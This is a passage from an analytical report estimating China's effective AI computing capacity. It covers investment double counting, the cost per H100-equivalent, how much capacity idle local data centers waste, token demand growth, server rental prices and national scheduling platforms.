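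The amount of overlap is unknown. If half of MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan is for computing and the NDRC's estimate includes all of that half, the two totals together cover 5.9 trillion yuan of distinct investment, of which 4 trillion is for computing (own calculation). Whatever the split, MIIT's total is smaller than the NDRC's and also covers 5G, so the NDRC's estimate must include spending that MIIT leaves out, perhaps by internet companies or on power supply.

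### How much of the money buys chips

Only part of the money a company actually spends on a data center goes to AI chips. MUFG reproduces an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's equipment costs $35 billion in total. AI chips account for 39 percent of that, networking 13 percent, land and buildings 11 percent, and power distribution 10 percent. Most of the rest goes to generators, backup power, cooling and other physical equipment.

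Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing equipment at $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utilities. Servers and networks therefore make up 68 percent of the total, compared with 56 percent for Bernstein's combined shares for chips, networking, other processors and storage. By either estimate, at least 32 percent of the money goes to things that add nothing to the EFLOPS total.

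If Bernstein's 39 percent share for AI chips held in China, about 1.6 trillion of the 4 trillion yuan would go to chips (own calculation). The true share could be higher, because construction is cheaper in China, or lower, because the "computing network" may include links between centers and the software that allocates work among them. In local projects, the share can stay close to zero for years if a city finishes its buildings and waits for customers before buying servers.

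### Guidance funds and double counting

In a government guidance fund (政府引导基金), a central or local government puts up part of the capital and tries to raise the rest from state companies, banks and private investors. These funds often invest in other funds, so the same yuan can appear in several announcements.

In an invented example, a central fund raises 10 billion yuan and puts 3 billion of it into a provincial fund. The province raises another 7 billion and announces a fund of 10 billion. The provincial fund then invests 2 billion in a local computing company, which borrows 3 billion more and announces a 5-billion-yuan computing center.

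| Way of counting | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three announcements | 25 |
| Distinct money raised or borrowed | 20 |
| Money for the computing center | 5 |
| Servers and networks, at Epoch's 68% | 3.4 |

The announcements add up to more than seven times what the center spends on machines. Only 5 billion of the difference is strictly double counting. The larger part is money that the funds still hold or have invested elsewhere. The gap would be wider if a fund failed to raise its full announced size.

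Rankings of private investment, by contrast, leave out much of China's state spending on AI. The most widely quoted, Stanford University's AI Index, put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, almost 12 times China's $9.3 billion. The index mainly covers funding that AI companies raise from investors, so it excludes the computing budgets of China's state telecom companies. China Mobile and China Telecom planned to spend 84.5 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on computing that year, more than the index's total for China. Such a ranking may include a guidance fund's stake in a startup if the deal becomes public, but it won't include money for a city's computing center.

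The ranking also omits American spending such as Microsoft's and Google's data centers, which are not private investment in this sense either. A fairer ratio would include company and state spending in both countries. MUFG comes closer to this by combining estimates from market research firms and Wall Street analysts. It projects AI investment in 2025 and 2026 at $850 billion in the United States and $200 billion in China, about 4 to 1. This forecast from mixed sources doesn't deserve much confidence, but the difference between 12 to 1 and 4 to 1 shows how much the ratio depends on whose spending is included.

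### Duplicated plans and tenders

Cities' own plans give some support to the concern behind Xi Jinping's question about whether every province had to develop AI. Yicai's urban research institute reviewed the plans for 2026 to 2030 and found AI among the favored industries in 119 of them, according to 赛格大道. The commentary compares this with China's 293 prefecture-level cities. 秦 (2026), in *壹快评｜257座城市要搞低空经济，怎么看？*, explains that the institute had plans for 291 of the 297 cities at that level or above. The share is 41 percent whether the total is 291 or 293.

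Other industries are worse cases than AI, which ranked fourteenth among the institute's industries. It was well behind the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, which 257 cities named, up from 23 in their previous plans.

An industry's inclusion in a city's five-year plan is weak evidence of spending on it. 秦 considers many of these entries aspirations, since most cities actually depend on industries such as food processing and farming. The lists also change quickly. Among 285 cities with plans for both periods, the average city dropped about eight industries and added about eight, nearly half its list. 秦 thinks that naming a fashionable industry in a plan has no downside for a local government, while a government that ignores one risks losing out on resources and in its next performance review.

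Local plans that mention AI don't always involve buying chips. *Securities Daily* reported in September 2026 that Guangxi's plan for its financial industry promotes AI in banking and that Hubei wants to combine AI with traditional industry. Dozens of cities can encourage their factories to use AI without wasting any computing, as long as they rent that computing from someone else.

Tenders are closer to real projects, but the figure of 458 for 2024 is hard to interpret, and 赛格大道 gives no source for it. Caijing, in an article translated by ChinaTalk, counted at least 30 tenders worth at least 27.5 billion yuan between January and mid-October of that year, an average of 917 million each. It is not credible that all 458 were that large, because they would have come to 420 billion yuan, about twice the combined 2024 budgets of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, China Mobile and China Telecom (own calculation).

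Most of the 458 tenders must therefore be small, or several must belong to the same project. One center can need separate tenders for its design, construction, servers and operation. ChinaTalk notes that Caijing's count was incomplete, so the number of distinct local projects was probably between 30 and 458, and closer to 30 if each project issued many tenders.

The known sums are also small beside local governments' other obligations. The Korea Times reports that hidden local debt was officially 6.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, and 27.5 billion yuan is 0.4 percent of that. A bad computing center can seriously hurt a county, but at the national level the tenders Caijing found are evidence of a widespread habit more than of a huge loss.

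### What an H100-equivalent costs

Because Chinese chips are slower, the same investment may buy less computing in China than in the United States. Epoch AI's directory of data centers includes cost estimates that can be used to calculate a price per H100e. The table uses the directory's pages for Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2, along with Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *AI data centers updates*. The last column is this report's calculation.

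| Site | Country | H100e | Capital cost ($ billion) | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | China | 81,000 | 6.4 | $79,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | 48,000 | 4.5 | $94,000 |
| Colossus 1 | US | 276,000 | 12.9 | $47,000 |
| Colossus 2 | US | 1,112,000 | 35.8 | $32,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | US | 1,019,000 | 31.2 | $31,000 |

On these figures, a dollar spent at Horinger buys 41 percent as much rated speed as a dollar spent at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 falls in between because some of its chips are older H100s and H200s.

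Epoch's *Methodology* applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt to every site, regardless of its chips or location. Epoch didn't find out what Huawei or SpaceX paid. Horinger comes out 2.5 times as expensive per H100e only because its chips need 2.5 times as much power for the same speed. The cost difference therefore restates the efficiency gap and adds no information about prices.

Epoch's estimates for Huawei's site in Wuhu show how sensitive the cost per unit of computing power is to assumptions about which chips are installed. On 6 November 2026, Epoch replaced most of the Ascend 910Cs in its estimate with Nvidia H20s and other models. The site's estimated computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated cost stayed at about $7.5 billion. The revision alone raised the cost per H100e from $77,000 to $142,000 (own calculation).

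Adjusting for local construction prices closes only a little of the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction at about $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. Horinger would cost $67,000 per H100e and Colossus 2 $31,000 if these figures replaced Epoch's $12 million and Epoch's $26 million per megawatt for servers and networks stayed the same (own calculation).

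The price of Huawei's servers matters much more. Epoch's flat rate implies that each Huawei chip at Horinger cost about $39,000, including its share of the server and network. Huawei may well charge less than that rate implies, but the cost per chip would have to be about $13,000, a third as much, for Horinger to match Colossus 2's cost per H100e (own calculation).

The announced cost of a center in Jiashan, a county near Shanghai, allows a rough check of the cost estimates. Chen reports a cost of 5 billion yuan and a capacity of 15,000 PFLOPS, which will double when the center is complete. If that capacity is an FP16 rating, the cost is $48,000 per H100e, or $24,000 if the 5 billion yuan also covers the second half. Both figures double if the local government quoted an 8-bit rating (own calculations). The resulting range of $24,000 to $97,000 includes the estimates for both countries, so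 this range doesn't show how much more China pays.

Going from 1,590 EFLOPS to the 2030 target of 9,800 means adding about 8.3 million H100e. Dividing the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan by that number gives about $71,000 per H100e, which is between the adjusted and unadjusted figures for Horinger (own calculation). The figure would be lower if China also has to replace many of its current chips by then. The similarity suggests that the investment estimate and the capacity target describe roughly the same construction, so citing both as separate evidence of China's future strength probably counts the same chips twice.

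## How much capacity local waste removes

Poorly used local centers probably waste about 6 to 15 percent of China's nominal AI capacity. The loss is limited because local governments own only a minority of the chips. Internet companies and state telecom operators own most of the rest. The estimate depends on how much of the capacity is local, how much of that local capacity customers use, and how much they would use if the centers were well run. Nobody publishes a firm national figure for any of these.

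### A formula for effective capacity

One way to estimate effective capacity is to sort the chips by type of owner, discount each group and add up what remains:

Effective capacity = the sum, over all groups of owners, of nominal H100e × relative use × suitability

Relative use is a group's actual rate of use divided by the normal rate for that kind of work, capped at 1. Suitability is the share of the group's capacity that can do the job. A local center with 1,000 H100e that runs at 30 percent, where 60 percent is normal, has a relative use of 0.5. If all its chips can run small models, its suitability for that work is 1, and its effective capacity is 1,000 × 0.5 × 1, or 500 H100e. Its suitability for frontier training is about zero, so its effective capacity for that work is also about zero.

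Dividing by a normal rate keeps the formula from counting spare chips and quiet nights as waste.

Deloitte (2024), in a report apparently written with Alibaba, left the step out when it weighted national shares of general computing power by use. It assumed that public clouds use about 40 percent of their capacity and private ones no more than 5 percent, so the weighting removes about 60 percent of even a well-run public cloud's capacity. The published result also doesn't follow from the inputs. Deloitte gives the United States 43 percent of the world's computing power, with 65 percent of that in public clouds. At 40 percent use, the public clouds alone come to 11.2 percent of the world total (own calculation), yet Deloitte's figure for the whole country is 9.54 percent.

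### What share local centers hold

There are no official figures on who owns China's AI chips, and Epoch AI treats Chinese customers as a single group in its estimates. The best starting point is a set of 2024 spending figures that Caijing collected and ChinaTalk translated. The shares are this report's own calculations.

| Builders | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 130 | 54% |
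| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5 | 35% |
| Local governments and state-owned companies | 27.5 | 11% |

These figures cover different kinds of spending. The 130 billion is a projection of the three companies' total capital spending, including land and ordinary servers, based on 50.4 billion in the first half of the year. The telecom figure is what the two operators planned to spend on computing. The local figure is the total of at least 30 tenders, some of which may pay for several years of work.

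The local share looks too high because the total omits ByteDance, Huawei and China Unicom, which didn't publish comparable figures. It also looks too low because Caijing's local count was incomplete and stopped on 16 October. Extending that count to the full year at the same pace gives 35 billion yuan, or 14 percent of the larger total. If the three missing companies spent 80 billion yuan together, which is only a guess, the share falls to about 11 percent. Without those companies, local projects would have had to cost 92 billion yuan to reach 30 percent, more than three times what Caijing found (own calculations).

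Each group's share of spending may differ from its share of computing power, because the groups bought different chips. Caijing estimated that China added 700,000 Nvidia H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. If the Huawei chips were 910Bs, at about 0.32 H100e each, they supplied 48 percent of the new rated speed. If internet companies bought all the H20s, and telecom operators and local governments split the Huawei chips in proportion to their spending, local centers would have about 12 percent of the new capacity (own calculation). The real division can't have been that neat, but the choice of chips doesn't seem to change the local share much.

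Newer evidence is indirect. Internet companies bought 67 percent of China's AI servers by value in 2025, as the discussion of card-hours noted, so other buyers bought 33 percent. If telecom operators and local governments made all of those other purchases, in the same proportions as in Caijing's figures, local governments bought 8 percent of the total. That estimate is high because banks, universities and factories also buy servers.

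Geography also limits how much capacity local waste can remove. Zhao (2026) reports in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* that more than 80 percent of the computing capacity China added in 2025 was in the regions of its eight national computing hubs. Less than 20 percent was therefore in the places where a new center is hardest to justify. But the hub regions also contain local centers, and the figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

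In *Computing power is productivity*, Shen (2026) attributes about 35 percent of domestic computing investment to the three state telecom operators. Caijing's 2024 figures give exactly the same share for only two of them, so Shen's figure may not be independent evidence.

Cloud market shares reflect sales, so they don't show how many chips local centers have. *流量生意到头了！移动、电信卖算力，有胜算吗？* (正解局, 2026) gives the three telecom operators about 30 percent of the market for rented cloud infrastructure, Alibaba 27.9 percent and Huawei 9.5 percent. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (CAICT, 2026), a study of AI computing services, lists Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the cloud arms of China Telecom and China Mobile as the five market leaders. A local center with 10,000 chips and no customers would have no market share and would be missing from both rankings.

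The largest companies' spending has grown so fast that the local share has probably fallen since 2024. Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in April to June 2026 alone, according to AP's *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026). That is about two and a half times the value of all the local tenders in Caijing's count, though some of the increase went to ordinary processors and higher component prices, which add nothing to the EFLOPS total. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together plan to spend at least 680 billion yuan this year. Local projects would have to cost about 87 billion yuan to make up 11 percent of total spending, even if that total left out the telecom operators (own calculation).

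The number of centers suggests the opposite. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article by Irene and Nick, cites a state newspaper's count of nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation in late 2024, with almost 400 more planned or under construction. By June 2026, more than 500 were in operation, according to government figures that 赛格大道 quotes. If most of the new centers are local, the 2024 spending figures miss much of what has opened since.

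Many of these centers are small, however. According to CAICT, Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, runs a platform that pools 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, mostly in the city, or an average of 178 PFLOPS each. If 450 of the country's centers were local and of that size, they would total 80 EFLOPS, under 4 percent of the official total for June 2026. At 400 PFLOPS each, the size of the well-known center in Wuhan, they would make up 8 percent (own calculations). The actual average could be higher, because Wuxi's centers may not have put all their chips on the platform and a few very large local projects could raise it considerably.

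Eleven percent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the local share, though it may well be too high. A share of 30 percent can't be ruled out, but it would require that Caijing missed most local spending and that the newer figures also make the local share look too small.

### The subtraction

Alibaba and the typical local center are close to opposite extremes in how much of their computing capacity they use. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, says that hardly any card in the company's cloud is idle. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Alibaba's results are consistent with the claim. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45 percent in the quarter that AP covered. Wu expected growth to speed up as the company added supply, whereas a company with many idle chips could sell more without adding any.

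Local centers, by contrast, seem to run at around 30 percent of capacity, judging by the estimates discussed earlier. Some do far better, and CAICT reports use of more than 80 percent at the Ningbo center since it opened in January 2023, so a center isn't wasteful just because a city built it. But the evidence only supports an average for the whole group.

The calculation takes 30 percent as the rate of use in local centers and 60 percent as the normal rate, which is the top of the range that TMTPost considered reasonable for public clouds. It assumes that all other owners run at the normal rate and that every chip is suitable for some work in demand, such as running small models. Local centers then lose half of their capacity:

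- If they hold 11 percent of the national total, the loss is 11 × 0.5, or about 6 percent.
- If they hold 30 percent, the loss is 30 × 0.5, or 15 percent.

Removing 6 to 15 percent from the September 2026 total of 2,592 EFLOPS leaves roughly 2,200 to 2,440 EFLOPS, or 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e (own calculations). The usage rates come from 2024 to 2026, so they don't exactly match the date of the total.

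Applying the popular claim that 80 percent is idle to the whole total would leave only 518 EFLOPS. That removes at least five times as much capacity as the calculation above, because it assumes that Alibaba's clusters are as idle as little-used centers in remote areas. Local waste alone could not cause an 80 percent loss. Even if local centers held 30 percent of the chips and used none of them, the other owners would have to lose 71 percent of their capacity for the national loss to reach 80 percent (own calculation).

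The next table shows the national loss under other assumptions (own calculations, rounded).

| Use in local centers | Normal rate | Loss if local share is 11% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 37% | 60% | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 20% | 60% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 90% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| 0% | Any | 11% | 20% | 30% |

The normal rate affects the result about as much as the local share does. Ninety percent is a fair standard only if "use" means that capacity is rented, rather than busy. The last row is the upper limit, because local waste can't remove more capacity than local centers have.

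The weakest assumption is that everyone else runs at the normal rate. According to ChinaTalk, Caijing found that idleness was worst in the clusters of local governments and state telecom operators, partly because both had bought Chinese chips that were usable but not yet good to use. The telecom operators affect the total more because their share is about three times the local share. If they also ran at 30 percent, the loss would rise by 17 percentage points to 23 percent, even with the local share at only 11 percent (own calculation).

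Caijing was describing 2024, and the telecom operators' business has improved since then. 正解局 reports that all three increased their revenue from computing services by more than 10 percent in the first half of 2026. They were also adding capacity quickly, so revenue could have grown even if many of their chips sat idle. Idle chips could therefore remove a fifth or more of national capacity, but most of that loss would be in the telecom operators' clusters rather than in the local centers that Xi Jinping and *Study Times* criticized.

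### Subtracting the same chip twice

Idle chips and unsuitable chips are often the same, so deducting the two losses separately can exaggerate the waste. For example, a local center might have 1,000 chips. 500 more of them are idle than would be in a well-run center, and 400 can't run the models customers want. Subtracting both numbers would leave only 100 effective chips, even if the 400 unsuitable chips were among the idle ones.

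Suppose a center has 1,000 chips, of which 500 are idle and 400 can't run its customers' models. If the two groups don't overlap, the center has 100 effective chips, but customers would then be using 400 chips that can't run their models. If the 400 unsuitable chips are all among the idle ones, the center has 500 effective chips. Multiplying the two rates, as the formula does if both describe the whole center, gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 300. This assumes that suitability has nothing to do with whether a chip is idle. In practice the two are strongly connected because customers avoid chips that don't suit them, so the answer should be closer to 500 than to 300.

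The safest method is to exclude the unsuitable chips first and then measure use among the rest. In this example, that correctly counts 500 of the 600 suitable chips as effective. China publishes no figures on use by type of chip, so this method can't be used nationally. The calculation above instead sets suitability at 1 and uses the low rate of use to account for both problems. If a center can't find customers for its old chips, its rate of use is already low, so deducting again for the chips' age would count the same loss twice.

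A similar mistake is to discount a chip for being slow when its H100e figure already reflects that. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, and cutting that figure because the chip is slow at training would count the same weakness twice. A deduction for a bad network or missing software would still be fair.

### Frontier training

Scattered local chips have a suitability of about zero for frontier training, so the formula removes all local capacity, however busy it is. This is 11 to 30 percent of the national total, or about 300,000 to 790,000 H100e at the September 2026 level (own calculation). Not all of the remaining capacity is frontier capacity either, since much of it serves users or is in medium-sized clusters.

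This deduction is a poor measure of what leading developers lost, because they seldom had access to the local chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers use through partners abroad. People in the industry described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best international ones. An idle center of Huawei 910Bs in Gansu does not reduce the capacity of a developer renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

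China did lose the chance to use the same money and chips better. If all the local chips had gone into clusters as suitable for frontier training as everyone else's are on average, China's frontier training capacity would be 13 percent higher with a local share of 11 percent, and 43 percent higher with a share of 30 percent (own calculation, dividing the local share by the remaining share).

Even the lower figure is probably too high for 2024. The H20 was on open sale in China until April 2025, so a city that bought H20s wasn't necessarily taking them from a developer. Huawei's chips were scarcer, but the leading developers wanted them mainly for inference. Local buyers may have done more harm in 2023, when companies and local governments rushed to buy A100s and H100s, which were scarce and very useful for training.

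The small size of local centers also limits what better planning could have achieved. If 450 centers matched Wuxi's average size, they would have about 81,000 H100e in total (own calculation), about as much as Huawei has at its Horinger site alone.

### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

ChinaTalk has also estimated China's computing power by adding up the work that the chips do. The result can serve as a check on either the number of chips or the share that is idle, but not both. ChinaTalk calculated the stock as follows.

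| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running inference at any moment | Sum of estimates for each use | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Smallest possible installed base | Inference plus training | about 558,000 |
| All Chinese AI chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

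The largest item in the first row is about 50,000 H100e for companies that build AI models into their own software. ChinaTalk estimated this from OpenAI's disclosures about its business customers and a guess that Chinese demand is 40 percent of American demand. Another 45,000 H100e is for surveillance, military and industrial systems, though the author was least confident in this number. About 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e.

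The 55 percent figure allows for low demand at night and spare capacity in systems that serve users. For training, ChinaTalk started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50 percent for likely underreporting, and scaled the result up to cover all the country's developers. It assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, which gives 2,336 hours per chip.

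The last step matters most. In it, ChinaTalk assumed a whole-fleet utilization of 20 percent, based on conversations and on figures others had proposed, to allow for chips in transit, newly installed or in reserve. If the rate is 10 percent, the stock is 5.6 million H100e, and if it is 30 percent, the stock is 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's figure of about 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average over this whole range. Going from 10 to 11 percent lowers the stock by about 507,000, while going from 20 to 21 percent lowers it by about 133,000 (own calculations).

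The more idleness one assumes, the more chips China appears to have. Someone who believes that 80 percent of the chips are idle can't subtract 80 percent from this estimate's 2.8 million, because that gives back the 558,000 that ChinaTalk started with.

The result is very close to Zakaria's count of chips, and the two authors didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither could have deliberately matched the other. The agreement still isn't strong evidence, because a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million would have agreed with almost any plausible count. ChinaTalk itself warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

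The calculation also seems to allow for idleness twice. The 20 percent is meant to be the share of chips at work, but the 558,000 already includes idle ones. On average, only about 34,000 H100e are training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). With the 237,000 running inference, that makes 271,000 at work. Dividing this by 20 percent gives a stock of 1.4 million, about half of ChinaTalk's result. A stock of about 2.7 million would require a rate of 10 percent (own calculations).

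ChinaTalk's workload estimate is probably too uncertain to show that only a tenth of the chips are working. If that were true, the assumption that most owners run at a normal rate would be badly wrong, and local centers would be a minor part of a much larger problem. CAICT cites official figures of 100 trillion tokens a day for China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. At that speed, 100 trillion tokens a day would need 5.2 million H100e running nonstop, which is 22 times the 237,000 in ChinaTalk's estimate and more chips than anyone thinks China has (own calculation).

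Part of the difference may be that the official figure includes tokens in users' prompts, which chips process much faster than they generate new ones, and tokens from small models, which need less computing per token. Even so, the gap is large enough that the true workload could be several times ChinaTalk's figure. Utilization would then be higher by the same factor for any given number of chips.

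Utilization has probably also risen since the end of 2025. Daily token use grew by 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to 140 trillion, while official capacity grew by 18 percent. In ChinaTalk's slowest scenario for 2026, inference doubles, which would require about 5 million H100e by the end of the year if utilization stayed at 20 percent. By September, China had 2.6 million H100e at home by the official count, and perhaps another million abroad. If demand did double, the country must have met it partly by getting more work out of the chips it already had.

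## Whether idle capacity can be brought into use

Most idle chips in local centers could still run models for users, and demand for that work is growing quickly. They are of little use for frontier training, even when connected to a national platform. Empty buildings with a power supply add no capacity until someone installs chips, and buildings unfit for AI servers need converting first. The largest reserve within reach is about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips in Hong Kong, which Beijing has not yet allowed into mainland China.

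### How fast demand is growing

Growth in inference is clearest in the number of tokens Chinese AI services process each day. The table combines figures from People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026), Tang's *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025* (2026), and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

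| Date | Trillion tokens a day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | People's Daily Online |
| Early 2025 | over 1 | Tang |
| End of 2025 | 100 | Tang |
| March 2026 | 140 | Tang |
| June 2026 | over 500 | TechNode |

The growth is real, but these figures may exaggerate it. The 2025 total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens averages 58 trillion a day, whereas growth at a constant percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion a day would average about 21.5 trillion (own calculations). Either most of the growth came early in the year or the annual and daily figures cover different services.

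The jump between March and June 2026 is even odder. Token use rose at least 3.6-fold while official capacity rose 16 percent, so each EFLOPS would have had to process three times as many tokens as before (own calculation). Busier chips could explain part of that. AI agents that resend long prompts at every step could explain more, because chips can reuse stored results for text they have already processed. The June figure may also cover more services.

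Electricity use supports a more cautious conclusion. Internet data services used 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, 40.8 percent more than a year earlier, according to official figures in ITHome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%*. Data centers in Gui'an, a western computing hub in Guizhou province, increased their use by 41 percent. Demand therefore seems to have reached at least some inland centers, although new servers draw power even when they are mostly idle.

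People in the industry also describe a shortage. Yicai Global quotes Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud as saying that demand is growing three times as fast as supply. Xie sells computing power, but Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies, also concluded that a lack of computing power was holding them back.

### Which chips customers will pay for

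Rents suggest that customers are very selective about chips. If any chip would do, a shortage this severe would quickly use up the spare capacity in local centers. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company, collects quotes for AI servers. The table uses three of its reports from September and October 2026: *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*; *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9*; and *910B4 64 units 15,500 South China 5090 up 12%*. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, assuming eight chips per server.

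| Chip | Monthly rent per server (yuan) | H100e per server | Monthly rent per H100e (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 46,000 | 1.2 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 132,000 | 8 | 16,500 |
| Nvidia A100 | 39,000 | 2.5 | 15,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | 87,000 | 8 | 10,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 66,000 | 6.1 | 10,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B4 | 15,500 | 2.3 | 6,800 |

Servers with Nvidia's A100 have about the same rated speed as servers with the 910B4, a version of Huawei's 910B, but they rent for two and a half times as much, even though Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. Faster memory may explain some of the difference. Software probably explains more, since A100 customers can keep using their CUDA programs. A100 rents were still rising in October, so age alone doesn't make a chip worthless while better ones are scarce.

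Even the 910B4 has a market. A server with eight of them probably draws about 5 kilowatts, so its electricity costs less than 2,000 yuan a month at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour (own estimate). Renting it out for well below 15,500 yuan a month is therefore better for the owner than leaving it idle. One distributor offered 64 of these servers at the same monthly rent whether the lease was for one year or three, which SMM took as a sign that suppliers wanted to lock in tenants. By contrast, SMM reports that a customer with a budget of 100,000 yuan per server a month couldn't find any H100s to rent for three months.

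Some chips would be worth more elsewhere. Owners asked 20,000 yuan a month for 910B4 servers that a customer could move to another data center, a third more than the 15,000 yuan for the same model online. Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager quoted earlier, also complained that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and that off-peak rates are no cheaper. Lower rates at night could attract work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents.

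These are mostly asking prices for small numbers of servers on different contract terms. Xie puts rentals at only 5 percent of China's computing supply, so the quotes are weak evidence about the private clusters that hold most of the chips. Still, they suggest that owners could rent out many idle chips for inference if they accepted low rents and helped customers with the software.

Renting out idle chips later does not recover the 2.4 billion card-hours that went unused in 2025. If a chip has a useful life of five years, two idle years waste 40 percent of it.

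### The surplus that was supposed to end in 2025

A 2024 forecast that China's overcapacity would end by mid-2025 was wrong for local centers. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many data centers were idle or underused. According to Tom's Hardware, builders had scrapped more than 100 projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. By then, the planning commission had banned small computing projects financed by local authorities and was tightening its reviews, partly to ensure that new centers had purchase contracts and met minimum rates of use.

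Use measured in card-hours was less than five percentage points higher in 2025 than in the first half of 2024. A year after the surplus was due to end, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) still found lower- and mid-tier capacity underused because of incompatible software, poor coordination between supply and demand, and weak scheduling. Advanced chips were in short supply at the same time, so no single end date for the surplus could have been right for both kinds of capacity.

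### What the national platform can and can't do

The National Data Administration hopes to put more idle chips to work through a national platform that monitors computing centers and directs jobs to them. At the end of July 2026, the platform monitored 1.45 million of the country's 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59 percent, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang 2026). In March, CGTN (2026) reported 1.37 million of 1.88 million, about 72 percent. On these figures, national capacity grew by 570,000 PFLOPS in four months, while monitored capacity grew by only 80,000 (own calculation). The July total looks high beside MIIT's figures, so the monitored share may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

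Monitoring a center is also much easier than assigning it work. At the end of 2025, the platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110,000 PFLOPS, Global Times reports. That was 7 percent of national capacity. Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that more than 20 organizations that dispatch computing jobs joined in August 2026, but the platform's name still included "trial and verification".

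MIIT oversees a separate platform, which by September 2026 linked the systems of all 31 mainland provinces and had more than 10,000 registered business users. In its report on the platform, Xinhua acknowledged that China's computing centers were scattered, that nobody had a clear inventory of them, and that regions coordinated poorly.

Either platform can help by sending a complete job to a center with suitable chips. For example, a company in Shanghai could fine-tune a model on servers in Gansu, and the distance would cause little trouble.

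Splitting one large training run among many centers is far harder. Suppose two centers train a trillion-parameter model together and exchange a 16-bit update for every parameter after each step. Each center would send 2 terabytes per step, which would take 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second line (own calculation). By comparison, a single eight-chip H20 server in one of SMM's listings has four network cards of that speed.

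Developers can reduce the problem by having sites exchange updates less often or by compressing the updates. That might work for two large sites with the same chips and a very fast connection. Hundreds of small sites would also have the problems with mixed chips described earlier. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to combine centers that use Nvidia's CUDA with centers that use CANN, Huawei's equivalent, even just to offer them as a single seamless cloud service.

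Engineers who want a large cluster put the chips as close together as they can. Sugon 8000, a 100,000-card system in Zhengzhou, has more than 1,600 kilometers of cable in a 2,000-square-meter room, according to Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026). Researchers plan a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometers between Shenzhen and Guizhou, HK01 reports. The link should make western data centers easier to use, but it won't remove the differences between their chips.

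### Empty buildings

Empty buildings can't relieve a shortage of chips. But if chips became plentiful, an empty building with power could save its owner the time it takes to build a data hall and connect it to the grid.

China's roughly 4.1 million empty racks have a nominal capacity of about 10 gigawatts, at 2.5 kilowatts each. That could power about 8 million H200s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server (own calculation), far more than China could buy. Much of the space is in older buildings that can't take such servers, so the usable capacity is smaller, but nobody has published a figure for it.

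Cabinet power is a good first test of whether a building is suitable. SMM's *Index consolidates, with delivery premiums for liquid-cooled data centers and servers* mentions cabinets in north China with 7 or 10 kilowatts each. An H200 server draws too much power for a 7-kilowatt cabinet and leaves no margin in a 10-kilowatt one. A site in south China has 8,000 cabinets, and liquid cooling can raise each to 20 kilowatts. If the owner upgraded all of them and the grid could supply the power, the site would have room for 128,000 H200s (own calculation).

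Unsuitable buildings need new power distribution and cooling, and perhaps a larger grid connection, which may take the longest. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* calls power infrastructure a key constraint because builders can't speed up grid work as easily as they can add servers. An old data center may therefore be worth converting if it already has a large grid connection, but otherwise conversion may save little time over building on a new site.

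### H200 chips held in Hong Kong

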